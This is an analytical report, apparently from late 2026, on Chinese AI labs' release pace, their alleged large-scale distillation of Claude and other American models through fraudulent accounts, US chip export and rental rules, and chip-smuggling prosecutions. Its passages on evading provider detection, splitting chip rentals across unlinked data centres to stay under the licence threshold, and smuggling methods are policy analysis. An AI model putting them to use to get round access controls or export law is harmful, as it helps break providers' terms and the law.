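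On July 31, 98 days after V4 Pro, DeepSeek released an updated V4 Flash, the smaller model in the family. It scored 154.4, five points above V4 Pro, a gain of 1.6 points a month. That pace is some evidence against permanently slow research. It fits better with a one-time problem finishing the base model, whether the problem was Huawei's chips or something else.

### What speeds releases up

Further training of an existing model takes little enough compute to explain most of a fast release schedule. Epoch AI estimates that K2 Thinking took 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations to train and K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴. These totals presumably include the K2 base that both models share, so the work specific to K2.5 was at least the difference, 1.6 × 10²⁴. A thousand H100s running at 40% of their peak speed could do that work in about 46 days. A laboratory with few chips can therefore release updates every two or three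 months, so frequent releases are weak evidence that it has many.

More computing power also helps. Moonshot credits K3.1 Pro's gains to a much larger post-training run, which implies that it obtained extra computing capacity after July or moved some from other work. A new base model like K3 is stronger evidence of access to chips than any number of K2 updates.

Competition leads companies to release models close together. In April 2026, Z.ai released GLM-5.1 on the 7th, Moonshot and Alibaba each released a model on the 20th, and V4 followed on the 24th. CnTechPost's *Moonshot releases and open-sources latest model Kimi K2.6* (2026) described increasingly fierce competition, with ByteDance and Tencent joining in. Moonshot also had investors to impress, having just raised more than $1.2 billion in two rounds. Rivals also push each other to build larger models. According to Prothom Alo's *China's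 Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* (2026), MiniMax was planning a model with 2.7 trillion parameters after DeepSeek and Meituan reached 1.6 trillion.

A company preparing to list its shares has an extra reason to release a new model. Z.ai listed in Hong Kong 17 days after releasing GLM-4.7. That model scored 2.7 points higher than GLM-4.6, which was released 83 days before it. This is a normal gain of about one point a month, so there is no sign that Z.ai rushed out a model with little improvement to impress investors.

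Holidays and conferences have a clearer effect on release dates. Z.ai, MiniMax and Alibaba all released models in the six days before the Lunar New Year of February 17, 2026, and R1 came out nine days before the holiday in 2025. Moonshot announced K3 in time to promote it at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, and a Reuters photograph in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026) shows its booth there the next day. A laboratory can rush or delay a release by weeks to match such a date without changing its underlying pace. This is another reason why rates calculated over two or three months are unreliable.

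### What slows them down

Gradient Flow's *China's AI Strengths Are Real. So Are the Structural Drags Behind Them* argues that chip shortages slow Chinese laboratories' cycle of building, testing and improving models. Moonshot's record fits poorly with the strongest version of this argument. The company had to pause new subscriptions after K3's launch because it lacked computing power, but it still released K3.1 Pro 99 days later.

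A chip shortage may reduce the monthly gain in capability before it reduces the number of releases. Epoch AI estimated from the stock market filings of MiniMax and Z.ai that final training runs use only a minority of each company's research computing, and the rest goes to experiments and other development work. A laboratory that loses chips can cut experiments first and stay on schedule for a while, but its later models would be weaker.

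Larger models also take longer to train, and a failed run can take months without producing a usable model. In both cases, outsiders see only a longer gap between releases. Once a model is released, its parameter count shows whether it is larger, but outsiders usually learn about a failed run only from insiders, as they did with DeepSeek.

A company can also finish a model and hold it back. scaling01 believes OpenAI and Anthropic were doing this in mid-2026 because they were unsure how the law would treat models with dangerous capabilities. A model's knowledge cutoff may hint at such a delay. If the cutoff is ten months before release, and the gap for similar models is only four or five, the company probably held the model back or spent unusually long on post-training. Service problems in the same months suggest a chip shortage instead.

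## Training on American models' outputs

A laboratory that is short of chips can still improve its model quickly by training it on a better model's answers, which is called distillation. American companies and officials say Chinese developers do this on an enormous scale. If distillation is the main source of Chinese progress, the gap between American and Chinese models could widen again once American companies cut off access.

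### How a model learns from another model's answers

The laboratory starts by writing prompts that exercise a skill it wants, such as fixing bugs in a large program. It sends them to the stronger model (the teacher) and stores the answers, preferably with the reasoning behind them. It then discards the bad ones, which is fairly easy in programming because code either passes its tests or fails them. Finally, it trains its own model (the student) to predict the teacher's answers token by token, adjusting the weights to reduce

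loss = −Σ log p(teacher's next token | prompt and teacher's earlier tokens)

where p is the probability the student gave to the token the teacher actually produced. The student never needs the teacher's weights.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes laboratories using its Claude models to produce tens of thousands of practice tasks for reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek using Claude to grade answers. This saves less computing than training directly on Claude's answers, because the new model still has to go through reinforcement learning.

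Training a model on a teacher model's answers takes less compute than having it find them through reinforcement learning. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries must generate about 1,000 attempts to get one success to learn from, while a capable teacher may supply a solution on the first try.

Training on the collected answers is cheap too. Anthropic attributes 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot. Suppose each yielded 2,000 useful tokens, or 6.8 billion in all. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so for a model like Kimi K2, with 32 billion active parameters, the total is

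6 × 32 billion × 6.8 billion ≈ 1.3 × 10²¹ operations.

A thousand H100s could do that in under an hour, using about 0.03% of the compute that Epoch AI estimates it took to train K2 Thinking. Nearly all the rest went to things that distillation doesn't replace, mainly training the base model.

### How much a student gains

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek, 2025) compares two ways of training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model. DeepSeek trained one copy by reinforcement learning and another on about 800,000 examples prepared with its own model, R1. On a 2024 mathematics competition, the first copy scored 47.0% and the second 72.6%, compared with 79.8% for R1 itself.

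The gains can also level off early. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a similar Qwen model on 1,000 carefully chosen questions with reasoning from Google's Gemini. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s and raised the model's result on the same competition from 8 problems out of 30 to 15. Training on all 59,000 questions in their collection raised it only to 16, while the Gemini model that supplied the reasoning solved 18.

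Skills learned by copying another model's outputs may not carry over to other tasks. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems in two ways. Reinforcement learning improved its mathematics and usually helped on other tasks. Copying a larger model's solutions also improved its mathematics, but often made it worse at tasks that needed no reasoning. A laboratory can reduce this problem by copying answers in many fields.

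These results apply only partly to flagship models. Kimi K3 is nearly 90 times the size of the largest student here, and a model already close to its teacher has less to learn from it.

### What the terms forbid

Distillation is legal in itself, and companies routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own large models. Anyone may also distill an open-weight model if its licence allows it. But OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models. Anthropic also doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so a Chinese laboratory that trains on Claude's answers without permission usually violates both the output and the access restrictions.

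Osmonbekov (2026) reported in June that US export controls did not cover unauthorized distillation, even when it broke a provider's terms. The White House accepts ordinary distillation but objects to the covert, large-scale kind. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), President Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, called legitimate distillation vital to open innovation, while the administration accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Claude Fable.

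### What American companies counted

Anthropic's counts are the best evidence of large-scale copying, because the company can see the traffic. In February 2026 it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it accused Alibaba of holding another 28.8 million through almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5 (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*).

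| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Accusation | Company's best ECI at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | February 2026 | 146.5 (V3.2) |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | February 2026 | 148.2 (Kimi K2.5) |
| MiniMax | 13 million | February 2026 | 146.8 (M2.5) |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | June 2026 | 153.6 (Qwen3.7-Max) |

Anthropic says it used technical records to link some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and senior Moonshot staff, and that other companies saw some of the same activity. It caught MiniMax's campaign before the resulting model came out. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

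The counts could be too low or too high. They omit any copying that Anthropic failed to notice and all copying from other companies' models. They may also include requests from unrelated customers, because the accounts often belonged to resellers that mixed those requests with the laboratories' own. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from an American think tank, notes that nobody has independently verified the figures.

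This activity is hard to detect because a single account can look like an ordinary user's. Alibaba's alleged exchanges average about 26 per account per day, which a busy programmer could easily match. Providers therefore look for repetition and coordination across many accounts.

A count of exchanges does not measure the capability a lab gained from copying. MiniMax had 87 times as many exchanges as DeepSeek, but their scores were only 0.3 points apart. The exchanges may have differed in value, and DeepSeek may have relied more on other teacher models.

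Other American companies have published less. OpenAI told a congressional committee in February that DeepSeek was using new, disguised methods to extract results from American models, according to the Taipei Times (2026). Google reported an attack involving 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare.

Anthropic has a stake in how people read its evidence because it competes with these laboratories and supports export controls. It argues that the laboratories' progress depends "in significant part" on copied capabilities, but the exchange counts don't establish that.

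### The September advisory

On September 8, 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made a broader accusation in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The advisory named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and called distillation the core of their development strategy, "not merely a supplement". The agencies inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns and did not measure what the copied data added to any model.

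Some details in the advisory are inconsistent, though the agencies may have intelligence they can't publish. They say DeepSeek copied from a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in late September 2025, eight months after R1. DeepSeek kept updating both models, so it may have copied from Sonnet 4.5, but then the advisory's dates are wrong. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI licenses for almost any use, so training on its answers would normally break no rules.

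The most important allegation for tracking China's capability is that Moonshot used "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3. Fable 5 was not yet on public sale on May 19, and K3 appeared on July 16. In those eight weeks, Moonshot could have collected Fable 5's answers and used them in post-training, but it could hardly have built a 2.8-trillion-parameter base model around them. If the allegation is true, the data could explain some of K3's skill at coding and agent work, but not its size or new design.

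The agencies wrote that Beijing was likely aware of the campaigns, but did not accuse it of directing them. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* makes the same distinction. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

### What Chinese documents and officials say

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, corporate disclosures and other documents, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments to ordinary industrial use (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026). In one example from 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples for training a Qwen model. In another, from 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese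 for smaller Qwen models.

The researchers described this work themselves, so there is little doubt that it took place. But the projects are small, and none shows how Alibaba trained a flagship model. The Shanghai team also warned that developers who rely too heavily on distillation could be left waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. One US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American models. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and the Reuters report includes no measurement that would settle the disagreement.

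At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments. In public, China's Ministry of Commerce said the accusations lacked evidence and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* reports a similar response in September.

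The ministry also argued that Chinese models follow American ones too quickly to be copies. This is a reasonable objection to the claim that K3 as a whole is a copy of Fable 5, but it is weak against distillation in general, because a laboratory can collect another model's answers and train on them within weeks.

### Traces in the lag

If copying drives Chinese progress, Chinese models should reach each level of capability a roughly fixed time after an American model at that level goes on sale. They should speed up when American models do, and fall behind when American companies withhold models or cut off access. If independent research drives progress, the lag should depend on how fast each side improves:

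change in lag = points gained × (1 / Chinese pace − 1 / US pace)

After March 2026, the US frontier rose by about 23 ECI points a year. If Chinese developers had continued at their earlier pace of about 14, every ten points would have lengthened the lag by

10 × (1/14 − 1/23) × 12 ≈ 3.4 months.

The evidence since then points the other way. On Raschka's index, Moonshot's lag shrank by a month between K3 and K3.1 Pro. Chinese models also kept pace when American progress sped up in late 2024. Both observations are consistent with distillation, which predicts a lag that stays short, but they could also result from the spread of published methods and, for K3.1 Pro, the larger post-training run.

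Withholding a model would be a better test of how much Chinese laboratories rely on American models' outputs, because they can't collect answers from a model they can't access. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public, but 16 days after its partners got access, OpenAI began selling GPT-5.5 Pro, which has about the same ECI. Chinese laboratories could then have trained on GPT-5.5 Pro's outputs instead.

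No one has completely cut off access either. OpenAI stopped serving China in July 2024 and had hidden o1's full reasoning from users, but SCSP estimates that R1 had narrowed the gap to about three ECI points by the following January. This is some evidence that distillation didn't play a dominant role, though OpenAI's models were still available through resellers. Alibaba's alleged campaign, the largest so far, came after Anthropic announced stronger defenses in February 2026. In an April memo, Kratsios argued that distilled models' abilities may not hold up as detection improves (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)), but no such decline has appeared.

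The campaigns that Anthropic described concentrated on coding, tool use and agents, which are K3's best areas. Copying would also predict a longer lag in cybersecurity, where American companies restrict what ordinary customers can get. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind in cybersecurity in October, compared with K3's overall lag of 4.4 months at release. But coding and agents are also what customers pay for, so a laboratory working independently might well choose the same priorities.

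Training on American models' outputs is a less likely explanation for K3.1 Pro's hacking ability, because those models often refuse hacking tasks. Moonshot attributed the ability partly to its own security exercises, but outsiders can't check that account.

Comparing ByteDance with Moonshot provides only weak evidence that distillation helps. ByteDance banned the distillation of rivals' models in 2023, according to The Next Web, and neither Anthropic nor the three agencies have accused it of the practice. It is much larger than Moonshot, but its models do worse on benchmarks. The companies differ in many other ways that could also explain the gap.

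Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, 2026 with an ECI five points above the previous record, offers a new test of whether Chinese progress comes mainly from distillation. If it does, the next Chinese updates should make unusually large gains within a few months, mainly in the skills that Fable 5.2 demonstrates to paying customers. If those updates improve at the usual pace, or improve just as much in areas where American models refuse to answer, independent research becomes the better explanation.

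## Which chip sales and rentals US rules forbid

Distillation can't replace the computing that goes into a large base model. Chinese laboratories need thousands of chips for that, and whether they can get them lawfully depends on the date. Nvidia could sell its H800 chip to a company in Beijing without a licence in September 2023, but needed one by December. Anyone counting smuggled chips has to check each sale against the rules in force that day.

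The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. It usually requires exporters to apply for a licence rather than banning sales outright, and it announces how it will judge applications. A "presumption of denial" means BIS will normally refuse, while "case-by-case review" means it might approve.

### The limits on chips

BIS released its first broad controls on AI chips for China on October 7, 2022, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). They covered chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia kept its Chinese customers by designing the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 chips that calculated at full speed but had slower connections. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test and began judging chips mainly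 by total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

On 8-bit numbers the chip is twice as fast, but each number has half as many bits, so the TPP is the same. In 2023 BIS set a general limit of 4,800. The H800 and H100 have the same TPP, which is more than three times that limit, so Nvidia then needed a licence for both.

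BIS can also change what is legal without publishing a rule. Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20, with a TPP of just under 2,400 to stay within the new limits. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that H20 exports to China needed a licence too, so an unlicensed sale that would have been legal in March was a violation in May. The government began granting licences that August.

### Chinese buyers outside China

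The October 2023 rules also require a licence to sell advanced chips to any company that is headquartered in China, or whose ultimate parent is, wherever the chips are going. Nvidia needs a licence, for example, to deliver H100s to Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore. The same rule applies to companies from Macau and the other countries under a US arms embargo.

On May 31, 2026 BIS issued guidance restating this requirement, and observers disagreed about whether it closed a gap. The doubt probably goes back to the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025 and which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, but left the text in the regulations for another 18 months. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that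 it was unclear during that time which parts still applied. A supplier could argue that the 2023 requirement had become part of the unenforced rule, and that Chinese subsidiaries abroad were therefore free to buy chips.

That argument looks weak. In January 2026 BIS stated that it would keep a presumption of denial for Chinese-headquartered buyers outside China, which would have been pointless if those buyers didn't need licences. But a policy for judging applications doesn't create a duty to apply. The requirement most likely never lapsed, but it is best to count sales to Chinese subsidiaries between May 2025 and May 2026 separately, because a court might see them differently.

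### The H200 exception

The January statement was part of a rule that relaxed controls on sales to China itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on January 15 and moved Nvidia's H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but faster memory. The new policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. These include the H200 and AMD's MI325X but not Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

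To get case-by-case review, the exporter has to meet several conditions:

- The chip was already on commercial sale in the United States when BIS published the rule.
- Sales to China won't delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity from chips for American customers.
- Total shipments of the chip to China and Macau stay at or below 50% of shipments to customers in the United States.
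- An independent American laboratory tests a sample from each shipment, in the United States, to confirm the chip's specifications.
- The buyer screens its own customers, to keep unauthorized users from reaching the chips over a network.
- The exporter lists any remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, the cap would let it send China at most 500,000. Outsiders can't easily work out the actual limit, because the exporter reports its American total to the government. They also can't tell from the policy how many H200s reached China, because BIS can refuse an application that meets every condition.

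The relaxation applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. Alibaba might get a licence to put H200s in a data center in Hangzhou, but BIS would presume denial for the same chips in Alibaba's own data center in Malaysia. An H200 that a Chinese company obtains abroad is therefore more suspicious than one it installs at home.

### Subsidiaries of listed companies

BIS also restricts particular companies by putting them on the Entity List, as it did with Z.ai in January 2025. A listed company can try to get around the restrictions by buying through a subsidiary with a different name. On September 30, 2025, BIS published a rule that would extend the restrictions to any company in which listed companies together own at least 50%, directly or indirectly.

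That rule was in force for about six weeks before the Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) suspended it from November 10, 2025 to November 9, 2026. The rule was due to return automatically after that, but the bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026), published on the last day, prolonged the suspension until January 10, 2027. As of early December 2026, a parent company's presence on the Entity List does not by itself put its subsidiaries on the list.

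For advanced AI chips this makes little difference, because any buyer headquartered in China needs a licence anyway. It matters more for ordinary servers and other goods that an unlisted Chinese company can buy freely.

### Rented chips

For years, Chinese companies could rent advanced chips that they couldn't buy. BIS advised in January 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the export regulations. The chips stay where they are and the customer receives only the results, so nothing has been exported. The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that until November 2026 the controls did not stop data centers from renting chips to customers in countries where selling the same chips would have required a licence.

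The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed this with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, meaning one that takes effect before the public has commented on it. The rule came into force on November 19. It requires a licence to supply the chips if the supplier knows they are for a data center that will give Chinese-headquartered customers access to more than 12,000,000 TPP. BIS will consider applications case by case. The rule still doesn't treat the rental itself as an export.

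The restriction depends on where the customer is headquartered, not where the data center is, so a data center in Norway that rents enough chips to Moonshot needs a licence just as one in Malaysia does. But BIS's summary refers only to overseas data centers, so Chinese companies can apparently still rent chips inside the United States. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) wrongly describes the restriction as covering data centers in embargoed countries.

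The operator also needs a licence if it installs chips for someone else and later switches them to Chinese customers above the threshold. Companies that were already renting out that much before the rule came out must have the licence by February 17, 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect. An application alone is not enough. The penalty for missing the deadline is "future export restrictions", so it is not clear that continuing the service would itself be a violation.

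The rules exempt chips used for commercial recommender systems, which choose what online shoppers and social media users see. This exemption could be large for ByteDance, whose TikTok app depends on such a system. An outsider who learns that ByteDance is renting thousands of chips abroad can't tell whether the company is using them to recommend videos, which is exempt, or to train its next Doubao model, which is not.

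The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, even if no Chinese company is involved. BIS considers these countries to have a higher than normal risk of diversion, meaning that a buyer passes the chips on to someone who has no licence for them. Buyers with US headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the transactions. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes this reporting as monthly. The exemption doesn't cover rentals, so an American cloud company in Malaysia still needs a licence to use its chips to serve Chinese customers above the threshold.

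BIS made it harder for chip factories abroad to treat a designer's advanced chips as exempt, and formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule.

### What 12,000,000 TPP amounts to

At 15,800 TPP per H100, the rental threshold is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

It takes fewer of the newer chips to reach the limit. The Blackwell chips in Nvidia's GB200 racks have a TPP of about 40,000 each, so 300 of them, or just over four racks, are enough.

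Both numbers are far smaller than the chip count of a frontier training cluster. xAI's Colossus data center opened in 2024 with 100,000 H100s, more than 130 times the threshold. Chinese laboratories have managed with far fewer chips, but DeepSeek still trained V3, the base model for R1, on 2,048 H800s, 2.7 times the threshold.

The rules limit how many chips a customer can use but not for how long, so a laboratory can still do a large training job by taking more time. The table shows how long 760 H100s running at 40% of peak speed would take to repeat some earlier training jobs, based on published estimates of each job's size.

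| Training job | Operations | Time on 760 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Turning Kimi K2 into K2.5 | At least 1.6 × 10²⁴ | At least 2 months |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, including its base model | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 5 months |
| Qwen3-Max | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 19 months |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 53 years |

The threshold therefore prevents anyone from training a frontier base model at a single overseas site without a licence, but it still allows them to update an existing model there. Most of Moonshot's gain from K2 to K3 came from updates.

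A laboratory can't avoid the limit just by splitting its order between buildings, because BIS adds together "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Two separate sites that each rent 400 H100s to Chinese customers need no licence, since each is at 6.3 million TPP, but they would need one if they were linked because their total would be 12.6 million.

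This test works best against large training runs, because chips that train one model together have to exchange data constantly. It is less effective against other uses. A laboratory could apparently rent 700 H100s from each of five unconnected companies and use all 3,500 to answer customers' questions or run separate experiments, which would leave more of its own chips free to train its next model.

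### Industry's objections

Data center operators have several complaints, including about the threshold and the linking test. Cloud companies routinely connect their sites, so if one has a few hundred chips for Chinese customers in each of several countries, BIS may count those sites as one data center. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider separating the computing that serves Chinese companies from the rest, and to address the threshold in public comments, which are open until January 19, 2027. Operators also have to investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers.

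The firm also calls some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable". If BIS now considers some of those rentals illegal, operators that relied on its 2009 and 2014 advice could face penalties for deals they had good reason to think were allowed.

In Southeast Asia the main worry is lost business. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, wrote that the crackdown could end the region's data center boom. Experts in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* (2026) also warned of damage to the region's reputation. US officials suspect Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore, of passing Nvidia chips to China. Singapore's government responded that it does not condone companies using their links with Singapore to get around other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*).

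The US government replies that rentals had become a way around the existing controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the change as bringing remote access into line with the rules on physical shipments, and credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing it. BIS did not ask for comments first, which the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows.

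The reply is convincing on rentals, because a rented H100 trains a model as well as one the laboratory owns, but it is weaker on the five countries. A Malaysian company with no Chinese customers now needs a licence for chips that an American competitor nearby can get without one. BIS can answer that it is easier to check a buyer before the chips arrive than to find the chips after they leave, but honest local operators still face the licence requirement because other companies broke the rules.

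### Counting violations across rule changes

The same transaction can move in or out of the violation count without any change in what Chinese laboratories receive.

| Transaction | Licence needed since | Position on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Selling H800s to a laboratory in China | October 2023 | Licence needed; BIS presumes denial |
| Selling H100s to a Chinese company's own data center in Malaysia | October 2023 | Licence needed; BIS presumes denial |
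| Selling H100s to a Malaysian data center with no Chinese customers | November 19, 2026 | Licence needed, unless the buyer has US headquarters |
| Continuing to rent 1,000 H100s in Malaysia to a Chinese laboratory | November 19, 2026 | The operator has until February 17, 2027 to get a licence |
| Continuing to rent 500 H100s in Malaysia to a Chinese laboratory | Never | No licence needed, if the data center has no other Chinese customers and no linked sites |

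Suppose ten unconnected data centers each start renting 1,000 H100s to a different Chinese laboratory. If the rentals start in October 2026, none of them breaks the rules. If they start in December without licences, all ten do, although they involve the same 10,000 chips. If each data center instead rents out 750 chips in December without a licence, there are no violations, and the laboratories still get three quarters of the computing power.

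Relaxing a rule has the opposite effect. A Chinese company that bought H200s from smugglers in 2025 might buy them with a licence in 2026. Investigators would then find fewer smuggled chips, although the company could have as many H200s as before, or more.

BIS also expected the number of licence applications to change with its rules. It forecast about 100 more a year after it relaxed the H200 policy, because companies are more likely to apply when they have a chance of success, and 245 fewer over the year in which it suspended the rule on subsidiaries. Neither forecast measures how many chips China obtained.

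To compare one year with another, a tracker should record each transaction's date, the number and type of chips, where the customer is headquartered and whether the customer bought or rented the chips. It can then apply the same standard, such as the October 2023 rules, to every year. It should count rentals separately and include lawful ones, because nearly all rentals before November 19, 2026 were lawful.

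## What smuggling prosecutions and penalties reveal

Criminal cases reveal shipment dates, chip types and quantities, and sometimes the buyers, details that outsiders can get from almost no other source. But prosecutors publish these details late, and much of what they publish at first is allegation. The main AI chip cases they announced between November 2025 and October 2026 mostly concern events from 2023 to mid-2025.

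### From a tip to a public case

An investigation can begin with a tip, a company's report of a suspicious order or a shipment whose paperwork looks wrong. BIS agents may then question the seller, detain the goods or do an end-use check to confirm that the chips are where the buyer said they would be. BIS can impose civil penalties itself, but only the Justice Department can bring criminal charges, so BIS refers serious cases there.

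Operation Gatekeeper, a Texas investigation, is the best-documented example. The Wire China reconstructed it from court documents. BIS agents detained a shipment of Nvidia chips in Atlanta in February 2025. In early May they received information about more chips in a New Jersey warehouse, and two days later they sent in an undercover agent. Agents soon removed the chips. The smugglers thought thieves had taken them and paid a $1 million ransom into a government-controlled account. When the smugglers came to collect the chips, agents were waiting.

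Alan Hao Hsu, the Texas businessman who bought many of the chips, pleaded guilty on October 10, but the court kept his plea sealed for 59 days. Sealing lets investigators pursue other suspects without warning them, and agents arrested two more men on November 28 and December 3. The court records became public on December 8 (KEDT, 2025). A count of smuggling cases made the day before would have missed this one, even though the first detention was ten months earlier.

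The unsealed records gave the value of the deals, the chip types, the dates and the general method. Filings in early 2026 named a Chinese company that had sought many of the chips. A trial could reveal more and would let the defense challenge the evidence, but most of the useful numbers are public before it starts.

How far to trust those numbers depends partly on the type of document they come from. A criminal complaint is a sworn statement, usually by an investigator. A Commerce Department agent swore to the Gatekeeper complaint that the U.S. Department of Justice (2025) filed against one of the two men. An indictment comes from a grand jury, which normally hears only the prosecution's side. Neither document proves its allegations. A guilty plea is a conviction, but only of the person who entered it.

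News reports often blur these stages. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* calls the March 2026 Thailand case an indictment. But two months later, Gerut (2026) wrote in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* that the government still had until June to decide on formal charges.

Officials' comments can also go further than the facts they release. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026), an FBI official said the defendant had allegedly sold the technology to "the Chinese government". *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) describes only one transaction in detail, and it ended with "a China-based buyer", who may not be the government.

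### The main cases

The table leaves out the $2.5 billion Super Micro case, in which one man has pleaded guilty and the company's co-founder denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*).

| Case | Value | Chips | Transit countries | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida front company | $3.89 million received from China | 400 A100s exported; H100s and H200s stopped | Malaysia, Thailand | At least one guilty plea, December 2026 |
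| Operation Gatekeeper | At least $160 million, including attempts | H100, H200 | Singapore; allegedly Canada | One man and his company pleaded guilty; two men pleaded not guilty |
| Thailand | $170 million for the first order, which failed | A100, H100, A800 | Thailand (planned) | Three people charged, March 2026 |
| California | More than $300 million | Not named | Malaysia, Singapore | One man charged, October 2026 |

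The Florida case is the smallest, but it has the clearest count of chips successfully exported. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), four people used a Tampa company that posed as a real estate business to buy chips and export them without a licence. Prosecutors alleged that they completed two exports, totalling 400 A100s, and that agents stopped two more, involving 50 H200s and ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s. Axelbank (2026) reported on December 8 in *Man pleads guilty in $4 million Tampa scheme to smuggle Nvidia chips* that a Tampa man had pleaded guilty to export violations.

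Hsu's guilty plea in Gatekeeper is firm evidence that the scheme existed, but it doesn't show how many chips reached China. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* says Hsu and others "exported and attempted to export" at least $160 million worth. The other two men were to stand trial in Houston. In June 2026 a judge there delayed the trial in an Nvidia smuggling case, apparently this one, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026). The judge also withdrew an order for prosecutors to hand over White House records about the decision to let Nvidia sell advanced chips to approved Chinese customers. On the day prosecutors announced Gatekeeper, President Trump had announced that the H200 would go on sale to China.

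In the Thailand case, no chips are known to have moved. Prosecutors allege that the group ordered 750 servers in October 2023, 600 of them with chips that needed a licence for China, and named a false buyer in Thailand. One company's compliance checks stopped the order. A later attempt to buy 500 servers also failed.

The values in the table add up to about $634 million, but that total doesn't measure what China received. More than a quarter of it is the failed Thailand order, and another quarter is Gatekeeper, where agents intercepted some of the chips. Nearly half is the California case, which is still an allegation.

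### How long the delays are

The delay before public disclosure can be measured from a scheme's first shipment or its last. Measuring from the first shows how long the scheme operated before the public learned of it, while measuring from the last shows how out of date the information is when it becomes public.

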